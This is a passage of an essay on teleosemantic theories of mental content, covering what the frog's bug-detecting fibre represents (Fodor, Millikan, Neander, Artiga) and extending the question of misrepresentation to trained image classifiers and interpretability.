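The test may also rule out small dark things as what the fibre represents. They fire the fibre only because they cast small dark images on the retina, while such an image would fire it whatever had cast it. The fibre would then represent the image and nothing in the pond. *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems* (Collins, 2009) examines three versions of Fodor's theory and rejects them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Fodor has to assume an "intact" perceiver. If "intact" means working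 as evolution shaped it to work, the theory relies on natural selection after all.

### Food, or something small, dark and moving

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on how it is used after the eye sends it. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving helped their ancestors when there was danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the signal needn't have been reliable, as long as it coincided with danger often enough for diving to be useful overall. A needless dive uses only a little energy, so the splash could mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms.

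The frog's eye produces the signal, and the system that controls the tongue uses it. That system helped ancestral frogs survive by feeding them, which it could do only when food was in front of the tongue. The signal therefore means "frog food here", and firing at an inedible pellet is a mistake. The theory also explains why the signal doesn't merely refer to a patch on the retina, since the frogs needed actual food to survive.

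But an ancestral frog benefited from snapping at a fly only if the fly was also free of disease and no crow was nearby. Critics argue that Millikan's theory therefore makes the signal mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the eye was never sensitive to anything that carried information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of signalling them.

Karen Neander applied a similar restriction much more widely. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the system was selected for responding to, and selection can only favour a sensitivity that exists. The frog's eye is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Its signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving", and responding to the pellet is not a mistake. She excludes the patch on the retina from the signal's meaning because the eye responds to the patch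 as a means of responding to the thing outside.

Neander's theory still allows for errors. A frog with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. If its visual system responds to these with the signal for small, dark, moving things, it is misrepresenting them.

People's intuitions about frogs are unlikely to decide between Millikan and Neander. *How Frogs See the World* proposes to test each theory by whether the contents it assigns fit the best scientific explanations of what animals do. Neander argues that this test favours her account, because vision science generally explains how an animal detects visible properties before it explains how the animal recognises anything deeper, such as food. Millikan can answer that the visible properties explain how the frog catches flies, but only the fact that flies are food explains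 why catching them did the frog any good.

### Too many candidates

Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle whether the detector's function is to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things. If flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat, snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we could describe the function either way.

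The usual reply, that selection depends on causes, works for hearts but doesn't help much with frogs. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and the two always go together, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the function and thumping is a by-product. The frog's eye responded to prey because the prey was small, dark and moving, and the frog benefited because the prey was nutritious. Both facts help explain why the mechanism spread.

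Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses dragonflies to separate two sources of the difficulty in saying what a detector represents. Certain nerve cells in a dragonfly fire only when a target one or two degrees wide moves in a particular direction. The dragonfly then gives chase, and catches its prey about 95% of the time. "Horizontal" indeterminacy is about which step in the chain from prey to cell the cell represents, such as the mosquito or the pattern of light it casts on the eye. "Vertical" indeterminacy is about which of the mosquito's properties the cell represents, such as being small, black, nutritious or not poisonous. Artiga argues that Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem, because the light pattern doesn't explain how the chase fed the dragonfly, but not the vertical one, because all those properties of the mosquito help explain it.

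Nicholas Agar proposed combining the candidate meanings, so that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Artiga objects that a theory can give a signal a definite meaning and still get that meaning badly wrong. His example, borrowed from Neander, is a theory on which every mental state means "Today is Tuesday".

Manolo Martínez proposed instead that the signal refers to the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together. Flies are small, dark and nutritious because they are flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Artiga combines this idea with Millikan's theory and also concludes that the frog's signal means "there's a fly".

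Lettvin and colleagues wrote that a frog "can be fooled easily" by a bit of dangled meat. Whether "fooled" is the right word depends on which theory of the detector's purpose we use.

| Theory | What the signal means | Inedible dark pellet | Small, dark piece of dangled meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Fodor | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct |
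| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct |
| Millikan | Frog food | Mistake | Correct |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Mistake | Correct |
| Martínez, Artiga | A fly | Mistake | Mistake |

Artiga thinks the theories don't need a special explanation of why the signal doesn't mean "fly or pellet". Pellets played no part in the evolution of these detectors, so "mosquito or pellet" is no more plausible as the signal's meaning than "mosquito or flying pig", and excluding such artificial combinations is a problem for philosophy in general. This is fair for laboratory pellets, but less so for seeds, which ancestral frogs presumably did see. To exclude "fly or seed", a theory has to appeal to the fact that seeds never fed a frog. *Frogs recognize prey* (Withrington, 2024) offers another version of the approach.

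### Inputs that evolution never tested

The anthropologist Dan Sperber introduced two terms that help describe these cases without settling what the signal means. A mechanism's proper domain is what it evolved to deal with, and its actual domain is everything in its present surroundings that meets its input conditions. The proper domain of the frog's bug detector is presumably the frog's prey, while its actual domain in a laboratory includes pellets and paper discs. Similarly, the actual domain of face cells includes portraits and masks as well as faces.

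The fibre's actual domain can change even if the frog does not. In the invented pond, 95% of the fibre's firings are at flies, but in a bare tank containing only moving pellets, none are. Someone who knew only the fibre's precision in the tank might conclude that it had nothing to do with food.

A detector sometimes responds most strongly to something outside its proper domain, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on the parent's bill to get food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands, though to us it looks much less like a gull. Oystercatchers will try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own.

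Selection can favour a preference for redder, sharper markings if chicks that have it get more food from real bills. It doesn't correct how chicks respond to a red rod, because they never encounter one. Similarly, training doesn't correct a classifier's response to static, because the training images don't include any. Some of the synthetic images that excited face cells may also be supernormal stimuli.

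Theories of content differ in a familiar way on whether the chick makes a mistake when it pecks at the rod, a supernormal stimulus. Pecking is a mistake if the chick's state means "food here". But if the state means "something red and high in contrast", the chick is right, and the rod is an unusually good example.

### What training selects for

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out that natural selection can't have given anyone an iPad detector, because iPads played no part in our evolution. Such a detector could instead get its function from learning or design, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) allows for both. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Mollo and Millière, who also treat training as a form of selection.

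*Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, an online dialogue, applies the idea to image classifiers. Suppose a classifier mistakes a raccoon for a cat. Measured by correlation, its "cat" state just carries information about cats and that raccoon. The dialogue suggests that researchers should study what training optimised a state to do, as well as what it does. Otherwise they may conclude that a detector is polysemantic when it is a cat detector that sometimes makes mistakes.

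Training optimises the network to lower a loss that depends only on its output and the recorded label. If annotators label toy trucks "truck", the network lowers its loss by giving them the same label. This suggests that training selects for matching the annotators' labels rather than for detecting the object itself.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It argues that their features first represent which words occur together, and that later training on people's judgements shifts them towards representing human beliefs. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a theory like Millikan's to the lists of numbers that stand for words in older language programs. He concludes that the lists describe the contexts in which the words appear.

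There is also a reasonable case that the detector's purpose is to detect the object itself. A network can learn to predict the label "truck" for new photographs only because trucks affect both the photographs and what annotators write. On a theory like Millikan's, we could say that trucks explain the network's success and that the occasional toy truck is noise. This argument is less convincing if annotators label toy trucks consistently, because the network then succeeds on those too.

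A theory like Neander's gives a third answer. Training can only strengthen a unit's sensitivity to something in the pixels, so a "truck" unit's function is to respond to whatever pattern lowered the error. That could be a wheel, a stretch of road or a non-robust pattern. The table shows what the three answers imply about a unit that fires at pictures without a truck.

| Why the "truck" unit fired | If training selects for trucks | If it selects for the label "truck" | If it selects for any useful pattern |
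|---|---|---|---|
| A toy truck, which annotators call "truck" | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A cat with faint patterns that predict "truck" | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| Interference from other features, with no such pattern present | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

The cat in the second row is the classifier's equivalent of the frog's pellet. If the patterns are Buckner's artefacts, such as traces of a camera, the response is still correct under the third answer, because those patterns lowered the error in training. The last row shows that a response can be wrong even by this undemanding standard.

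Training also makes a disjunction the correct description of what some units do. GoogLeNet's cat-and-car unit probably lowered the loss by helping the network recognise both. If so, "cat or car" is a fair description of its function, and its response to a car is not an error. A reader commenting on the *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I* dialogue argued that a network could recognise objects perfectly with units for "horse or night cow or submarine", as long as it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement. Training adjusts every weight but optimises only the output of the whole network, so a single unit may not have a simple function.

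A classifier's function can't be determined from its finished weights alone, either. Philosophers illustrate this with Swampman, a creature that forms by accident and matches a living person atom for atom. On the standard theories, which base function on history, nothing in Swampman's head has a function, so none of his thoughts are true or false. Many people find this hard to accept. Similarly, a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained classifier's weights would label the same raccoon a cat, but under those theories the label wouldn't be a mistake.

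Some accounts of error don't depend on the detector's history. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network whose workings nearly match a simple step-by-step procedure. If the network treats two inputs as the same where the procedure separates them, it is natural to say the network misrepresents them, and this may help explain a wrong label. Another comment on the dialogue ties error to prediction. Someone who takes a cow for a horse at night is wrong because they expect to see a horse when the light comes on. This account works well for people, but a classifier that only outputs a label may make no further prediction to check.

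### Purpose does not predict the errors

Even if everyone agreed with Millikan that the frog's fibres are for finding food, we would know only that firing at an inedible pellet is a mistake, not that the fibres will do it. From their purpose alone, we might expect them to respond to a motionless fly and ignore a moving paper disc. Lettvin and colleagues had to test the fibres to learn otherwise.

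Paul Pietroski illustrates this gap with the kimu, imaginary animals hunted by the snorf. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill towards the red sunrise. The snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climb saves the kimu's lives, and the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory, the state that red causes in the kimu means something like "fewer snorf this way". Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk towards it. Her theory counts that as a mistake, but predicting it requires knowing that the kimu are drawn to red.

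Neander's description, "something small, dark and moving", predicts the response to the pellet much better because it includes what the eye is sensitive to. But that information came from experiments, and the description still leaves out a lot, including the fact that a tenth of a second of darkness silences the fibre and that a dot has no effect when the background moves with it.

Knowing what a classifier is for is also not enough to predict what will set it off. The owners of the gun detector at Kenwood could not have predicted what would trigger it just from knowing that it was meant to find guns. An attacker can calculate a perturbation from the gradient without knowing what the network is for.

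A detector's purpose helps somewhat in choosing which inputs to test. Selection or training is a reason to expect a detector to work well on the kinds of input that occurred during that process, but much less reason to expect this for other kinds. A tester could therefore start with inputs that meet the detector's conditions but were rare or absent during selection or training. The tester still has to try these inputs to find out which ones fire the detector.

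### The view that there is no definite answer

Some philosophers think the frog's signal has no single correct meaning. Daniel Dennett denies that there are definite facts about functions or meanings independent of how we interpret things. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, Frances Egan says that neither informational theories nor those based on function pick out content as precise as we usually assume mental states have. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and argue that such theories can't account for mental content at all. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection succeeds only if two separate demands both apply to the theories.

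Bergman accepts that the meaning of the frog's signal is indeterminate but considers this fairly harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares it to vagueness. There may be no exact number of hairs that separates bald people from the rest, but some people are clearly bald. Similarly, whether the signal means "fly", "frog food" or "something small, dark and moving", a live fly is a correct target and a damaged frog's own leg is a mistake. These meanings differ on whether pellets and meat are correct targets. Bergman also thinks the indeterminacy explains why philosophers keep disagreeing about the frog, and he sees good reasons why it need not extend to human beliefs.

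The disagreement could matter more for a classifier, because attackers and unfamiliar surroundings can make the disputed cases common. But engineers can count errors without a theory of content. If a school buys software to find guns, an alert for a chip bag is a false alarm by the school's standard, whether or not anything in the network means "gun".
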